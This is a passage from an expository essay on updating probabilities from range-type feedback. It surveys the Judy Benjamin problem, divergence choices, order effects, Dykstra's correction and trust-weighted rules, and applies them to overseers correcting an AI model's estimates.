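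*The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (Lukits, 2014) also defends the projection KL answer and argues that its opponents misapply independence assumptions. *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin* (2020) argues that this answer is better than leaving the probability of Blue unchanged, but finds that it violates Reflection, the requirement that possible updates average to the prior.

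### When the condition is a fact about the user

Safety feedback often has the same form as the officer's message. Suppose a chatbot gives a probability of 0.20 that the user is a minor, and a probability of 0.25 that a certain answer would cause harm if the user is a minor. An overseer says, "If the user is a minor, the risk is at least 75%." The constraint set is convex, and each of the divergences below raises the conditional risk to exactly 0.75, but they lead to different probabilities that the user is a minor.

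Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019), in *Learning From Conditionals*, give a general formula for each divergence, from which these figures follow:

| Divergence | Judy: P(Blue), prior 0.50 | Chatbot: P(minor), prior 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse KL | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| Hellinger | 0.517 | 0.158 |
| Projection KL | 0.533 | 0.126 |
| Chi-squared | 0.556 | 0.097 |

Hellinger distance compares the square roots of probabilities, and chi-squared divergence adds up squared differences, each divided by the prior probability. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (Brody, Friston and colleagues, 2026) defines rational updating by an angle between square-root probabilities. Minimizing this angle selects the same distribution as minimizing Hellinger distance.

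If the chatbot follows stricter rules whenever P(minor) is above 0.15, a warning about minors would switch those rules off under projection KL. This would probably surprise the overseer, who said nothing about the user's age.

### Four responses to Judy's problem

Van Fraassen came to doubt the popular answer of 0.50. According to Grove and Halpern, he and two colleagues later adopted the principle that an update must agree with conditioning whenever conditioning applies, and took the limiting case to refute the intuition that Blue's probability should never change. But several measures satisfy this principle and give different probabilities for Blue.

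Grove and Halpern keep Blue at 0.50 by having Judy condition on the message as a true report of the officer's beliefs, without minimising anything. They assume that she trusts the officer, that she initially regards all distributions the officer might hold over the four areas as equally likely, and that the officer would have sent a message of this form in any case. The officer's probability for Blue is then independent of the officer's probability for the headquarters area given Red, so the message is no evidence about Blue. This holds even if the officer's figure is 1, because they read it as "within a tiny margin of 1", which doesn't strictly rule anything out. They stress that other assumptions could lead to other answers. For example, if the officer would have mentioned Red territory only on suspecting that the patrol was there, Judy should become less confident of being in Blue.

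*A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (Douven and Romeijn, 2009) argues that Jeffrey conditioning can handle the case after all. Judy treats P(Red) staying at 0.50 as part of her input, which fixes the probabilities at 1/8 and 3/8 for the two Red areas and 1/2 for Blue. This is *Adams conditioning*, which changes some probabilities conditional on an event while keeping the event's own probability. Minimising inverse KL has the same effect. *A Unified Characterization of Belief-Revision Rules* (Dietrich, List and Bradley, 2014) shows that the same two axioms characterise Bayes' rule, Jeffrey conditioning and Adams conditioning, so Adams conditioning is less ad hoc than it may look.

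Douven and Romeijn also reject the argument from the limiting case. In their example, Sarah and her sister plan to have drinks at a hotel tomorrow. Her sister tells her that they won't be able to if it rains, because a wedding party will be using the indoor area. Conditioning on "either no rain or no drinks" would lower Sarah's probability of rain, which seems absurd. Eva and colleagues reply that Sarah also learns that the indoor area will be unavailable, and that if she conditions on both facts, her probability of rain stays the same. That reply seems right, so the example doesn't undermine Williams's point about certainty.

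Sometimes, however, the condition should become less probable. In another of Douven and Romeijn's examples, Kate suspects that Henry robbed a jeweller but doubts that he could shoot anyone. When she learns that if Henry was the robber, he also shot the jeweller, she becomes less confident that he was the robber. To cover such cases, Douven and Romeijn add weights to Hellinger distance to represent how reluctant a person is to change each probability. A developer would need a definite rule for setting the weights, but Douven and Romeijn offer none and suggest that choosing an update may be "an art".

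### Expected accuracy and guaranteed accuracy

Eva and colleagues want one divergence for all cases, and choose inverse KL because of its connection with accuracy. Suppose a distribution's penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual state. Under the prior p, the expected penalty for adopting q is −Σ p(s) ln q(s), which exceeds the expected penalty for keeping p by exactly KL(p‖q). Minimising inverse KL therefore gives the member of the constraint set with the highest expected accuracy under the prior. Other proper scoring rules, under which people do best by reporting their real beliefs, lead to other distances, none of which is an f-divergence. Wroński (2018) also argues for inverse KL in *In Good Form*, based on several update problems including Judy's.

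The weak point is that Judy must judge accuracy by a prior that the officer has just told her is partly wrong. The worst-case argument for projection KL avoids this. If the officer's 3/4 is correct, projection KL improves Judy's expected log score by 0.063 nats whatever the true probability of Blue. With inverse KL, the improvement is 0.131 if she is certainly in Red territory and zero if she is certainly in Blue, with an average of 0.065 if the odds really are even. By raising the probability of Blue, which looks like wishful thinking, Judy gives up some of her gain in Red territory to guarantee a gain in Blue. She doesn't need that guarantee if she has good reason for her even odds, and neither does a chatbot whose estimate of the user's age is based on solid evidence.

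Minimising inverse KL never changes the probability of the condition, which Eva and colleagues admit is sometimes wrong. They describe a scientist, Lena, who learns that a hypothesis makes a certain experimental result likely. If she already expected that result, the hypothesis should become more credible, and if she expected the opposite, it should become less so. They propose that Lena first decide whether the probability of the hypothesis should rise, fall or stay the same, and then minimise inverse KL with that as an extra constraint. But this constraint gives only the direction of the change, not its size. Inverse KL is lower when the hypothesis's probability changes less, so if the only requirement is that it fall, there is always a nearer distribution in which it falls by less.

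Lena's case suggests that the chatbot should lower P(minor) if it has separate evidence that no harm will occur, because the overseer's warning makes that evidence count against the user being a minor. If it expected no harm mainly because it thought the user was an adult, the warning gives it no reason to lower P(minor).

### Squared distance

If the Brier score, which uses squared errors, replaces the logarithmic penalty, the same accuracy argument supports squared Euclidean distance. The philosophers Hannes Leitgeb and Richard Pettigrew made that argument in 2010. Their rule differs from the f-divergences even for a single event, because it adds the same amount to the probability of every state in which the event occurs instead of multiplying those probabilities by the same factor.

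In the patch example, that raised the share of flaws that are exploitable from 20% to 35%. The result also depends on how finely the model divides the states. If it had listed two kinds of exploitable flaw with a probability of 0.03 each, each of the three flaw states would gain 0.10, and the share would rise to 43%.

Ben Levinstein's reply to Leitgeb and Pettigrew, as Eva and colleagues recount it, uses a more extreme case. You are nearly sure that the car behind a door is red and that ghosts don't exist, and you regard the two questions as unrelated. Then you glimpse the car, and it doesn't look red. If your probability that it is red falls from 0.98 to 0.02, and your prior for ghosts is 0.01, the squared-distance rule raises the probability of ghosts to about 0.48. This is a strong reason not to use the rule for feedback, since a model has many beliefs unrelated to any particular correction.

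Adding up the absolute differences does no better because, as *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) points out, minimizing that distance can't determine a single distribution even when the feedback is an exact figure for one event. In the patch example, every way of dividing the extra 0.30 between the two flaw states gives the same distance.

### Feedback that makes the choice matter

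If the engineer gives separate ranges for A, B and C, all f-divergences with a strictly convex f still produce the same update. The model multiplies the three prior probabilities by a common factor, except that any probability that would cross a bound is set to that bound. The updates agree because the minimum depends only on how the ratios of new to prior probability are ordered, and f′ preserves that order whenever f is strictly convex.

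Different divergences give different answers when feedback ties the probability of one group of states to that of another. Comparisons and conditional probabilities do this, as do separate figures for events that can occur together, such as flaws in two unrelated patches. A choice between two complete estimates, like those of the research institutes, can also make their answers differ.

An overseer can sometimes prevent the disagreement between divergences by adding a constraint. Eva and colleagues prove that if Judy adds the constraint that P(Red) stays at 0.50, every f-divergence gives the same answer as inverse KL. The chatbot's overseer could likewise say that the warning is no evidence about the user's age. Otherwise, the developer's choice of divergence determines whether a warning about minors lowers the chatbot's probability that the user is a minor.

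## Several ranges, in sequence or in conflict

Several engineers may comment on a patch. If all their ranges concern the same event, every f-divergence still gives the same update, but the result can depend on the order of the ranges.

Suppose the model starts with P(flaw) at 0.30 and receives the ranges "60 to 80%" and "70 to 90%". In that order, it moves to 0.60 and then to 0.70. In the opposite order, it moves straight to 0.70 and stays there. Either way it reaches the point in the overlap nearest to 0.30, and the same is true of any overlapping ranges for one event. If the ranges are "60 to 80%" and "50 to 55%", which do not overlap, the model ends at 0.55 when "50 to 55%" comes last and at 0.60 when "60 to 80%" comes last. Any rule that always puts the probability in the latest range will depend on the order when two ranges do not overlap, because the two final answers must lie in different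 ranges.

### Ranges for two related events

Order can also matter when the ranges are compatible. The model predicts both whether another patch has a flaw and whether the project's maintainers will later revert (undo) it. One engineer says the probability of a flaw is at least 70%, and another says the probability of a reversion is at most 30%.

| | Flaw, reverted | Flaw, kept | No flaw, reverted | No flaw, kept | P(flaw) | P(reverted) |
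|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| Flaw range, then reversion range | 0.274 | 0.288 | 0.026 | 0.412 | 0.562 | 0.300 |
| Reversion range, then flaw range | 0.461 | 0.239 | 0.034 | 0.266 | 0.700 | 0.495 |
| Both ranges together | 0.287 | 0.413 | 0.013 | 0.287 | 0.700 | 0.300 |

Raising P(flaw) to 0.70 also raises P(reverted) from 0.40 to 0.575, because most reverted patches have flaws under the model's prior. Lowering P(reverted) to 0.30 then pulls P(flaw) down to 0.56, below the 0.70 bound. In the opposite order, P(reverted) rises from 0.30 back to about 0.50. The last row shows the joint projection, which is the distribution nearest to the prior among those that satisfy both engineers' ranges.

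The model can reach the joint projection by applying the two ranges repeatedly. P(flaw) is 0.562 after the first round, 0.677 after the second and 0.697 after the third, and it continues towards 0.70. Statisticians have used this method since 1940 to adjust tables of counts to known totals. Csiszár proved in 1975 that, with finitely many states, it converges to the joint projection if every constraint is linear. An exact figure for an event's probability is a linear constraint. The method works for these two engineers' ranges because each update puts the model outside the other engineer's range, so both bounds act like exact figures throughout.

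### Dykstra's correction

Repeated projection can miss the joint projection when one range makes another unnecessary. Suppose the engineers had said that a flaw is at least 55% likely and a reversion at least 70% likely. From the same prior, applying the reversion range alone raises P(flaw) to 0.575, which already satisfies the flaw range, so the result is the joint projection. But if the model applies the flaw range first, P(flaw) rises to 0.55, and applying the reversion range then raises it to 0.673. Both ranges now hold, so further rounds change nothing, and the model is left with a distribution whose projection KL from the prior is 0.213, compared with 0.184 for the joint projection.

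*An Iterative Procedure for General Probability Measures to Obtain I-Projections onto Intersections* (Bhattacharya, 2006) gives a continuous example of the same failure. It starts from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 and requires the averages of both x and x² to be at least 0.7. Since x² is never larger than x on this interval, the second requirement implies the first. Projecting onto the first anyway changes the answer, and later projections don't undo the change.

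The remedy comes from Dykstra (1985), in *An Iterative Procedure for Obtaining I-Projections onto the Intersection of Convex Sets*. For a list of ranges, the steps are:

1. Project the prior onto the first range, and record the factor by which each state's probability changed.
2. Project the result onto the next range, record the factors for that range, and continue to the end of the list.
3. On returning to a range, divide out the factors recorded at the last visit to it. Then project again and record the new factors in place of the old ones.
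4. Repeat until the probabilities stop changing.

After the division the probabilities may not add up to 1, but rescaling them does not affect the projection.

In the example, the first visit to the flaw range multiplied the flaw states by 1.375 and the others by 0.75. On the second visit, dividing out these factors and rescaling leaves P(flaw) at 0.529, so it still has to rise to reach 0.55, but by much less than before. On the third visit, P(flaw) is already above 0.55 and needs no increase. P(flaw) is 0.673 after the first round, 0.590 after the second, and 0.575 after the third, which is the correct answer.

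The multipliers are the reason only inequalities need the correction. An exact figure can push a probability up or down, so a later visit can undo an earlier push that went too far. A lower bound can only push up, and once the probability is above the bound, plain projection leaves it unchanged, even if an earlier push went too far. Dividing out the old factors lets the model recalculate the push each range needs, given the others. Bhattacharya and Dykstra show that the procedure amounts to adjusting one range's contribution at a time while holding the rest fixed, and that it converges steadily to the correct solution.

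To use the correction, a model has to store the earlier ranges and their factors. A model that stores only its current distribution needs its overseers to repeat the earlier ranges. Zhao studies an agent of this kind that receives comparisons and minimises inverse KL. Starting from probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for A, B and C, the agent learns that B is at least as likely as C and then that A is at least as likely as B. After the second update its beliefs no longer satisfy the first comparison, and repeating the first makes them violate the second. Zhao proves that if the comparisons are compatible and each keeps recurring, the agent's beliefs approach a distribution that satisfies them all, which in this example is one third each. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this distribution is the nearest to the original prior.

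### Ten overseers who agree

Joint projection makes the order of compatible ranges irrelevant, but it also makes the number of overseers who gave them irrelevant. If ten engineers each say "60 to 80%", a model that starts at 0.50 moves to 0.60 after the first report, and the other nine have no effect. Suppose each engineer also started at 0.50 and found independent evidence that favours a flaw by 7 to 3. Conditioning on all ten pieces of evidence then multiplies the model's odds by 7/3 ten times, which gives about 4,784 to 1, a probability of 0.9998.

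Which of these answers is right depends on how many separate sources of evidence lie behind the reports. If all ten engineers read the same test log, it counts only once, and conditioning gives 0.70. Projection also gives the repeated reports no extra weight, which is correct in this case, but it stops at the lower bound. If the ten relied on three independent logs, the answer is about 0.93.

The model may not know how many sources there are, but unanimous reports are a reason to suspect a shared one. Suppose that an engineer reports "60 to 80%" if their log points towards a flaw and "20 to 40%" if it doesn't, and that a log points towards a flaw 70% of the time when there is one and 30% of the time when there isn't. If there is a flaw, ten engineers with independent logs will all report "60 to 80%" only 2.8% of the time, whereas ten who share a log will do so 70% of the time. After ten such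 reports, a model that started at a 50% probability of a flaw would reach 0.9998 if it were certain that the logs were independent. It should reach only about 0.92 if it initially gave a shared log a 1% chance, and about 0.76 if it gave one a 10% chance.

The calculation would be different if the engineers were estimating a rate, such as the share of a contributor's patches that have flaws. Ten independent surveys that each put the rate at 60 to 80% would make it more certain that the rate lies in that range, but would not push the estimate towards 100%.

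### When Jeffrey updates commute

Ten factors of 7/3 have the same effect in any order because they are multiplied together. In Jeffrey conditioning, order can matter when the inputs are new probabilities. Setting P(flaw) to 70% and then P(reverted) to 30% gives a different result from setting them in the reverse order, as with the two bounds.

In 1978 the philosopher Hartry Field proposed describing each input by how much it multiplies the odds of an event, instead of by the event's final probability. Updates of this kind always give the same result in any order. Carl Wagner, a mathematician, later argued that the alleged order problem had caused "much unjustified concern". In Wagner's view, two people have learned the same thing if their odds changed by the same factor, not if they ended up with the same probability.

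*Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025) applies the idea to other people's opinions. In its example, a reader starts with relative weights of 3 for "E and F", 1 for "E only", 2 for "F only" and 4 for "neither". When one columnist gives E 80%, the reader multiplies the weights of the two E states by 8 and the others by 2. When another gives F 60%, the reader multiplies the weights of the two F states by 6 and the others by 4. The final weights are in the proportions 18:4:3:4 whichever column is read first. If the reader instead moved halfway to each columnist's probability, P(E) would end at 0.603 or 0.610 depending on the order.

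Pettigrew and Weisberg also prove that multiplying odds is the only way of combining two probabilities that makes Jeffrey conditioning commute in every case, provided the method has four properties. When the other person is at 50%, the result must rise with one's own starting probability. The result must also change continuously, stay at 50% when both people are at 50%, and remain the same if the two people swap opinions. Pettigrew and Weisberg acknowledge that this last requirement suits only people who are equally competent and well informed.

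A range limits the final probability, so a model has to convert it into a factor before these results apply. The final probability may then fall outside the range, as it did with the two reviewers who agreed on 0.70. A fixed factor also causes problems if one piece of evidence affects how much another should count. If the model learns that the engineer's memory checker was faulty, it should divide out the factor it applied for the checker's result, which again requires a record.

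### Impossibility results

In *Choice under Limited Uncertainty*, Damiano considers three requirements for a rule that picks a single distribution when an agent knows only that the true one belongs to a given set. First, if the agent settles the probabilities of events one after another, the order should not affect the result. Damiano proves that this is equivalent to requiring that the agent keep their chosen distribution after learning that it gives some event its correct probability. Second, the labels of the states should make no difference, and third, similar sets should lead to similar choices. According to Dominiak and colleagues, no rule meets all three requirements in general, although Damiano identifies a class of sets for which exactly one rule does.

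This is only a small problem for projection, which meets the requirement about confirmation. If the model has moved to 0.60 and then learns that 0.60 is correct, its distribution still fits, and no other distribution that fits is closer to the prior. Projection does violate the requirement about labels whenever the prior treats two states differently, but a model with good reasons for its prior should violate it in that case.

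*Bayesian consistent prior selection* (Chambers and Hayashi, 2005) proves a more troubling theorem. Suppose someone knows that the mix of red, blue and green balls in an urn lies in a certain set, and chooses one distribution from it. Then they learn that all the green balls are gone. They could condition their chosen distribution on this fact, or condition every distribution in the set and choose again. The theorem is that with three or more states, no rule for choosing gives the same answer both ways for every closed convex set, even if every distribution in the set gives all the states positive probability.

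The proof uses a chain of four sets. For any two neighbouring sets, there are two colours such that removing either one makes the sets identical. The rule must then choose the same odds between two different pairs of colours in both sets, and therefore the same distribution. So it must make the same choice from the first set as from the last, which is impossible because those two sets have no member in common.

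For a fixed prior, projection is a rule of this kind, so it must fail for some sets. The original patch, with its prior P(flaw) of 0.30, is an example. After "60 to 80%", the model is at 0.60. If it then learns that the patch is not in the "no flaw, good style" state, conditioning raises P(flaw) to 0.84. If it had learned this before receiving the range, P(flaw) would have risen from 0.30 to 0.60. Conditioning every distribution in the engineer's range allows any value from 0.60 upwards, so the model would then have stayed at 0.60. The better answer depends on whether the engineer had already taken the style into account when giving the range. If not, 0.84 is reasonable.

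Chambers and Hayashi conclude that one must give up at least one of four things: holding a single distribution, choosing it from the given set, updating by Bayes' rule, or ignoring how one got the information. A model that keeps the whole range gives up the first. Chambers and Hayashi prove that if a set contains only the mixtures of two distributions, any consistent rule must keep all of it. Stewart and Quintana, in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, also favour sets for combining several people's opinions, because no method that produces a single distribution is compatible with as many ways of learning.

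### When no distribution fits

If one engineer says "60 to 80%" and another says "50 to 55%" about the same flaw, the constraint set is empty, so there is nothing to project onto. At least one range is wrong if both describe the same probability, but each may correctly describe what that engineer's own evidence supports. Suppose that both engineers started from 0.50, have independent evidence and privately hold the midpoints of their ranges, 0.70 and 0.525. Starting from 0.50 and conditioning on both sets of evidence then gives about 0.72.

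A model that cannot condition needs some other policy, such as sequential projection, which gives priority to the most recent range. This makes sense if an engineer is correcting an earlier statement, or if the later engineer has seen the earlier range and knows more. Otherwise the model's belief depends on who happened to reply last, and anyone can control it by waiting until the others have replied.

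A weighted compromise allows the model to miss a range. The model minimises its projection KL from the prior plus a penalty for each range, equal to a weight times the distance by which P(flaw) falls outside that range. The order of the ranges no longer matters. From 0.30, with a weight of 2 on each range, the model settles at 0.55. To bring it up to 0.60, the weight on "60 to 80%" would have to exceed the other by about 1.25. With equal weights, the prior in effect breaks the tie in favour of the engineer whose range is closer to it.

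The same bias appears if the model assumes that one engineer is right and moves to the nearest distribution that fits either range, which here means 0.50. Dominiak and colleagues show how someone could exploit this. In their setup, two informed senders with opposite aims each claim to tell a receiver the true distribution, and the receiver adopts whichever claim is nearer to the prior. When the penalty for lying is large enough, one sender tells the truth and the other makes a false claim that is closer to the prior, so the receiver adopts the false claim. In a numerical example, the receiver chooses an action of 0.327, compared with 0.32 without any information and 0.40 if they knew the truth.

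The remaining option is for the model to refuse to update. It keeps its distribution, reports that the two ranges conflict and asks the engineers what each of them relied on. Their answers could reveal a mistake, reliance on the same log or two independent findings, and each calls for a different update. But a careless or hostile overseer could block any correction by sending a contradictory range, so a model that refuses also needs a rule about whose ranges can block an update.

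## Ranges that are wrong or already satisfied

Two conflicting ranges reveal an error, but a single wrong range does not, and a model that projects will satisfy it in full. Projection is guaranteed to bring the model closer to the truth only if the range contains the true probability, a condition called coverage. The guarantee for classifiers that learn from sets of label distributions requires coverage as well. Projection also assumes that a range gives the model no new information if it already contains the model's estimate, and this assumption can fail too.

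### What a wrong range costs

Suppose the model is right that P(flaw) is 0.30 and the engineer's "60 to 80%" is wrong. Moving to 0.60 then costs the model 0.184 nats of expected log score. If the true figure is 0.70, the same move gains 0.317 nats. Let c be the chance that the range is right. Obeying pays on average if

0.317c > 0.184(1 − c),

which means that c must be above about 37%. In this two-case example, the engineer could be wrong more often than right and the model would still do better by obeying than by ignoring the range.

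The break-even point is low partly because the lower bound is a cautious place to stop. It rises if the model moves further:

| New P(flaw) | Gain if truth is 0.70 | Loss if truth is 0.30 | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.212 | 0.047 | 18% |
| 0.60 (projection) | 0.317 | 0.184 | 37% |
| 0.70 | 0.339 | 0.339 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 0.311 | 0.583 | 65% |

This partly answers the complaint that the prior should not decide which end of the range the model moves to. The complaint is reasonable if the range is certain to be right, but if the range may be wrong and the prior is the most likely alternative, stopping at the near end hedges against that error.

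The figure of 37% depends on the two cases chosen. For any true probability t, moving from 0.30 to 0.60 changes the expected score by

t ln(0.60/0.30) + (1 − t) ln(0.40/0.70) ≈ 1.253t − 0.560,

which is positive when t is above 0.447. Because this is a straight line in t, what matters over many reports is the average true probability behind them, not how many of the ranges have coverage. If the truth were 0.50 every time, every range would be wrong, yet obeying would gain 0.067 nats per report. If the truth were 0.10 whenever the engineer was wrong, the range would have to be right 58% of the time. Bolder ranges need better engineers too. "90 to 95%" pays only if it is right about 57% of the time, assuming that the truth is 0.90 when it is right and 0.30 when it is wrong.

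### How often people's ranges contain the truth

Psychologists have mostly studied ranges for quantities, such as a distance or next year's inflation. People tend to make these ranges too narrow for the confidence they state, a bias called *overprecision*. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answer, and about 43% of the answers fell outside. Experts are overprecise too. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey found that senior financial executives' 80% ranges for stock market returns contained the actual return only 36% of the time. In *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024), Campbell and Moore found that economic forecasters were on average 53% confident in their forecasts but right only 23% of the time.

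The executives' 36% is not comparable with the break-even point of 37%. The executives gave ranges for the market's return, and anyone can check a year later whether the return fell inside them. The engineer's range is for a probability, and whether or not the patch turns out to have a flaw, the outcome won't show whether 0.70 was the right probability beforehand. The engineer also hasn't said how confident they are that the range is right, so there is no stated confidence level to compare with a hit rate.

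Someone can still check such ranges over many cases by collecting the patches the engineer rated "60 to 80%" and counting how many had flaws. If only 45% did, many of the ranges must have been too high. But even if 70% did, every range could be wrong, because the true probability of a flaw might have been 50% for half of the patches and 90% for the other half.

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) had 377 people look at photographs of faces and give the probability that each person pictured was over 21, which was true of half of them. The usual measure of error is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Answering 50% every time gives an error of 0.25. The median participant's error was 0.267, so at least half of the participants would have done better by always answering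 50%. About one answer in seven was 96% or higher. These were quick judgements by non-specialists (the median answer took four seconds), so they are weak evidence about a security engineer who has read the code. They do suggest that a developer should check an overseer's record before treating that overseer's ranges as hard constraints.

### Moving part of the way

If the engineers have a 37% chance of being right, obeying the range and ignoring it are equally good on average. The average true probability is then 0.447, and a model that moved there would do better than either by about 0.048 nats. In general, the best estimate in the two-case example is 0.30 + 0.40c, where c is the engineers' chance of being right. Full projection moves the model to 0.60, which is the best estimate only if c is 75%. It moves the model too far if the engineers are less reliable than that, and not far enough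 if they are more reliable.

The simplest softer rule mixes the projection with the prior:

new = w × prior + (1 − w) × projection.

Dominiak and colleagues call this weighted Inertial Updating and interpret 1 − w as trust in the source. They derive it by dropping the axiom that an agent must adopt any exact distribution it receives. Instead, they require the agent to keep its current distribution when a report matches it, and to respond to a mixture of two exact reports with a mixture, in the same proportions, of its responses to each.

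With w at one half, the model moves from 0.30 to 0.45. This is attractive because, as the table shows, it keeps two thirds of the gain from a correct range and incurs only about a quarter of the loss from a wrong one. It also leaves the odds of exploitable to unexploitable flaws unchanged, because those odds are the same in the prior and the projection.

The right amount of trust in a range differs from the chance that the range is right. In the two-case example, an engineer who is right 60% of the time should bring the model to 0.54, which is 80% of the way to the bound. Richardson (2025) argues more generally in *Learning with Confidence* that trust differs in kind from probability. If an untrusted source tells you something you already believe, you should still think it probable, even though you have learned almost nothing from the source.

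Richardson's basic example is a partial form of conditioning. Someone who learns an event φ with trust α moves from P to

(1 − α)P + α(P given φ).

A trust of 0 leaves the belief unchanged, and a trust of 1 is ordinary conditioning. Richardson also counts Jeffrey conditioning as a full-trust update, even when the new probability is only 0.60, because it completely replaces the event's old probability and applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. By the same test, projection onto a range is a full-trust update. An engineer who doubts their own judgement therefore can't express that doubt just by giving a wider range, since projection enforces "40 to 90%" as strictly as "60 to 80%".

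Trust also determines the effect of repeated reports. If the model moves a fraction s of the way to full acceptance and then a fraction s′ of the remaining distance, it covers s + s′ − ss′ of the distance in total, so two reports with trust of one half have the same effect as one with trust of three quarters. The model would move from 0.30 to 0.45 and then to 0.525, and further reports would bring it closer to 0.60. Richardson intends this formula for independent reports. If the engineer merely repeats the same opinion, the model should not move again, but the mixing formula does not distinguish a repeated opinion from an independent report.

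When partial updates concern different events, their order usually matters. Richardson's solution is to alternate between them in ever smaller steps, which in the limit amounts to learning both at once. In the earlier conflict between "60 to 80%" and "50 to 55%", if the model trusts both engineers equally, many tiny steps towards each range would bring P(flaw) to 0.575, halfway across the gap between them, wherever the model started. Unlike the compromise that penalises missed ranges, this one doesn't favour the engineer whose range is closer to the prior.

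None of this shows a developer how much trust to give. That question has a definite answer in the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity with noisy sensors, which Richardson also discusses. If the current estimate has variance σ² and the sensor's noise has variance r², the best update moves the estimate a fraction σ²/(σ² + r²) of the way towards a new reading. A more certain estimate should therefore move less in response to the same reading. Using a single fixed w for every prior doesn't account for this. The weight on a prior of 0.30 should depend on whether it rests on a thousand audited patches or on none.

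### A fixed target inside the range

Ke, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Learning from a Black Box*, propose a rule for people who take advice from an algorithm without knowing how it works. The *Contraction Rule* is

new = ε × prior + (1 − ε) × ρ,

where ρ is a belief that agrees with the advice and ε is the weight on the prior. Both can differ from one piece of advice to another, but neither depends on what the person believed beforehand. In weighted projection, by contrast, the target is the nearest point of the range, so it does depend on the prior.

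The rule follows from two main requirements. The first is that if one person is less confident than another that some action is better than some alternative, hearing the same advice must not make that person the more confident of the two. This must hold for every pair of actions, including those the advice didn't mention. Ke and colleagues show that the advice must then scale the difference between any two people's beliefs by a common factor, ε, without changing its direction. Otherwise, the two people's order of confidence would reverse for some pair of actions. The belief ρ is the only one that the advice leaves unchanged. The second requirement is that someone who keeps hearing the same advice from independent sources of equal quality must eventually accept it. This puts ρ among the beliefs that agree with the advice and keeps ε below 1.

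If ρ puts P(flaw) at 0.70 and ε is one half, a model at 0.30 moves to 0.50. If other engineers repeat the range, it moves to 0.60 and then 0.65, so it can pass the lower bound, where projection would stop. The rule also lets a developer trust some ranges more than others. Given what psychologists have found about overprecision, they might well trust "69 to 71%" less than "60 to 80%".

A drawback of the fixed target is that it is a complete distribution, so someone has to decide what it implies about matters the engineer never mentioned. If half of the flaws in ρ are exploitable, one report raises the model's estimate of the exploitable share from 20% to 41%. A developer could avoid this by building ρ from the model's prior odds, but ρ would then depend on the prior, and the rule would no longer be the one that Ke and colleagues derived.

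Alternating advice causes another problem. If engineers take turns saying "60 to 80%" and "20 to 40%", with targets of 0.70 and 0.30, the model's probability eventually alternates between 0.567 and 0.433 and never settles. Ke and colleagues prove that no rule can both meet their requirement about confidence and guarantee that evenly balanced advice leads in the long run to indifference between the two recommendations. In the published version of the paper, they show that the rule can create and reinforce both recency bias and disagreement between people, but that following every recommendation completely is not always better.

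Ke and colleagues consider it an advantage that repeated advice leads to a moderate belief rather than the near-certainty a Bayesian would reach, as in the example of the ten engineers with independent evidence. They think few people trust their own theory of an opaque algorithm enough to be nearly certain. Their caution is reasonable for an unfamiliar adviser, but a patch either has a flaw or doesn't, and many independent findings ought to establish which.

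### When the estimate already lies in the range

If the model's estimate is already in the range, projection leaves it unchanged. Weighted projection does too, for any w, because the prior and the projection are identical. Weighting protects the model from wrong ranges but doesn't help it learn from ranges that already contain its estimate.

The example of two reviewers who both reached 0.70 showed that agreement can be strong evidence. The Contraction Rule responds to agreement, but sometimes in the wrong direction. With the target at 0.70 and ε at one half, a model at 0.78 would drop to 0.74. That is sensible if the engineer has seen everything the model has seen and typically means 0.70. If the engineer and the model have independent evidence, as the two reviewers did, the report should instead raise the model from 0.78 to about 0.89.

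A confirming range can also make an estimate firmer without changing it. Suppose the model puts a contributor's flaw rate at 70%, with as much confidence as if it had seen 7 flawed patches out of 10. An engineer who has reviewed 40 other patches from the same contributor, 28 of them flawed, says the rate is 60 to 80%. The best estimate is still 70%, but it now rests on 50 patches. If the next ten patches are all sound, the estimate should fall to 58%, whereas it would fall to 35% without the engineer's information. A model that stores only "70%" cannot record this difference. It would need a distribution over the flaw rate and an estimate of how much evidence supported the engineer's range.

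### How people respond to AI advice

The judgements of faces described above were the first half of each round in Kovach and colleagues' experiment. After each judgement, participants received advice from an "AI Assistant" that the person was more likely over or under 21, and could revise their probability. Each of the 377 participants, all US residents, saw 160 faces. They received $6 and could win another $6. Their chance of winning depended on the accuracy of one randomly chosen answer, which was equally likely to come from before or after the advice. Kovach and colleagues told about half of the participants nothing about the AI. They told the rest that it was right about 76% of the time, and gave its success rates for people over and under 21. After dropping 68 rounds that ran out of time, they had 60,252 pairs of beliefs.

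The advice amounts to a range, since "more likely over 21" means a probability of at least 0.50. Participants who strongly disagreed with the advice moved the most. Those who had given 0.10 or less and then heard "over" went from an average of 0.025 to 0.318, a little over 60% of the way to 0.50. Those who had given 0.90 or more and then heard "under" went from an average of 0.976 to 0.776, about 40% of the way. Participants who had started on the wrong side of 0.50 but within 0.10 of it moved by only about 0.08.

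People mostly ignored advice that agreed with them. Kovach and colleagues estimated that the average change vanished for priors above 0.62 after "over" and below 0.31 after "under". Both thresholds lie some way inside the literal ranges, so people at 0.55 who heard "over" still tended to move up a little, whereas projection onto "at least 50%" would have left them at 0.55. They may have taken "more likely" to mean more than just above 50%. Information about the AI's accuracy made little difference. The threshold after "over" was 0.64 for people who knew nothing about the AI and 0.59 for those who had its success rates.

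Kovach and colleagues then compared three rules. One was a distorted form of Bayes' rule,

new odds = e^α × (likelihood ratio)^β₁ × (prior odds)^β₂,

which allows people to underweight the advice or their prior and to lean towards one answer. The others were the Contraction Rule and weighted projection. They fitted each rule to 70% of the data, tested it on the rest, and repeated this for 100 random splits. They also fitted the rules to each participant separately:

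| Rule | Fitted parameters | Squared error on test data | Predictable variation captured | Participants fitted best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted Bayes | 3 | 0.0402 | 42.0% | 37.7% |
| Contraction Rule | 4 | 0.0336 | 90.9% | 34.5% |
| Weighted projection | 1 | 0.0336 | 91.4% | 27.9% |

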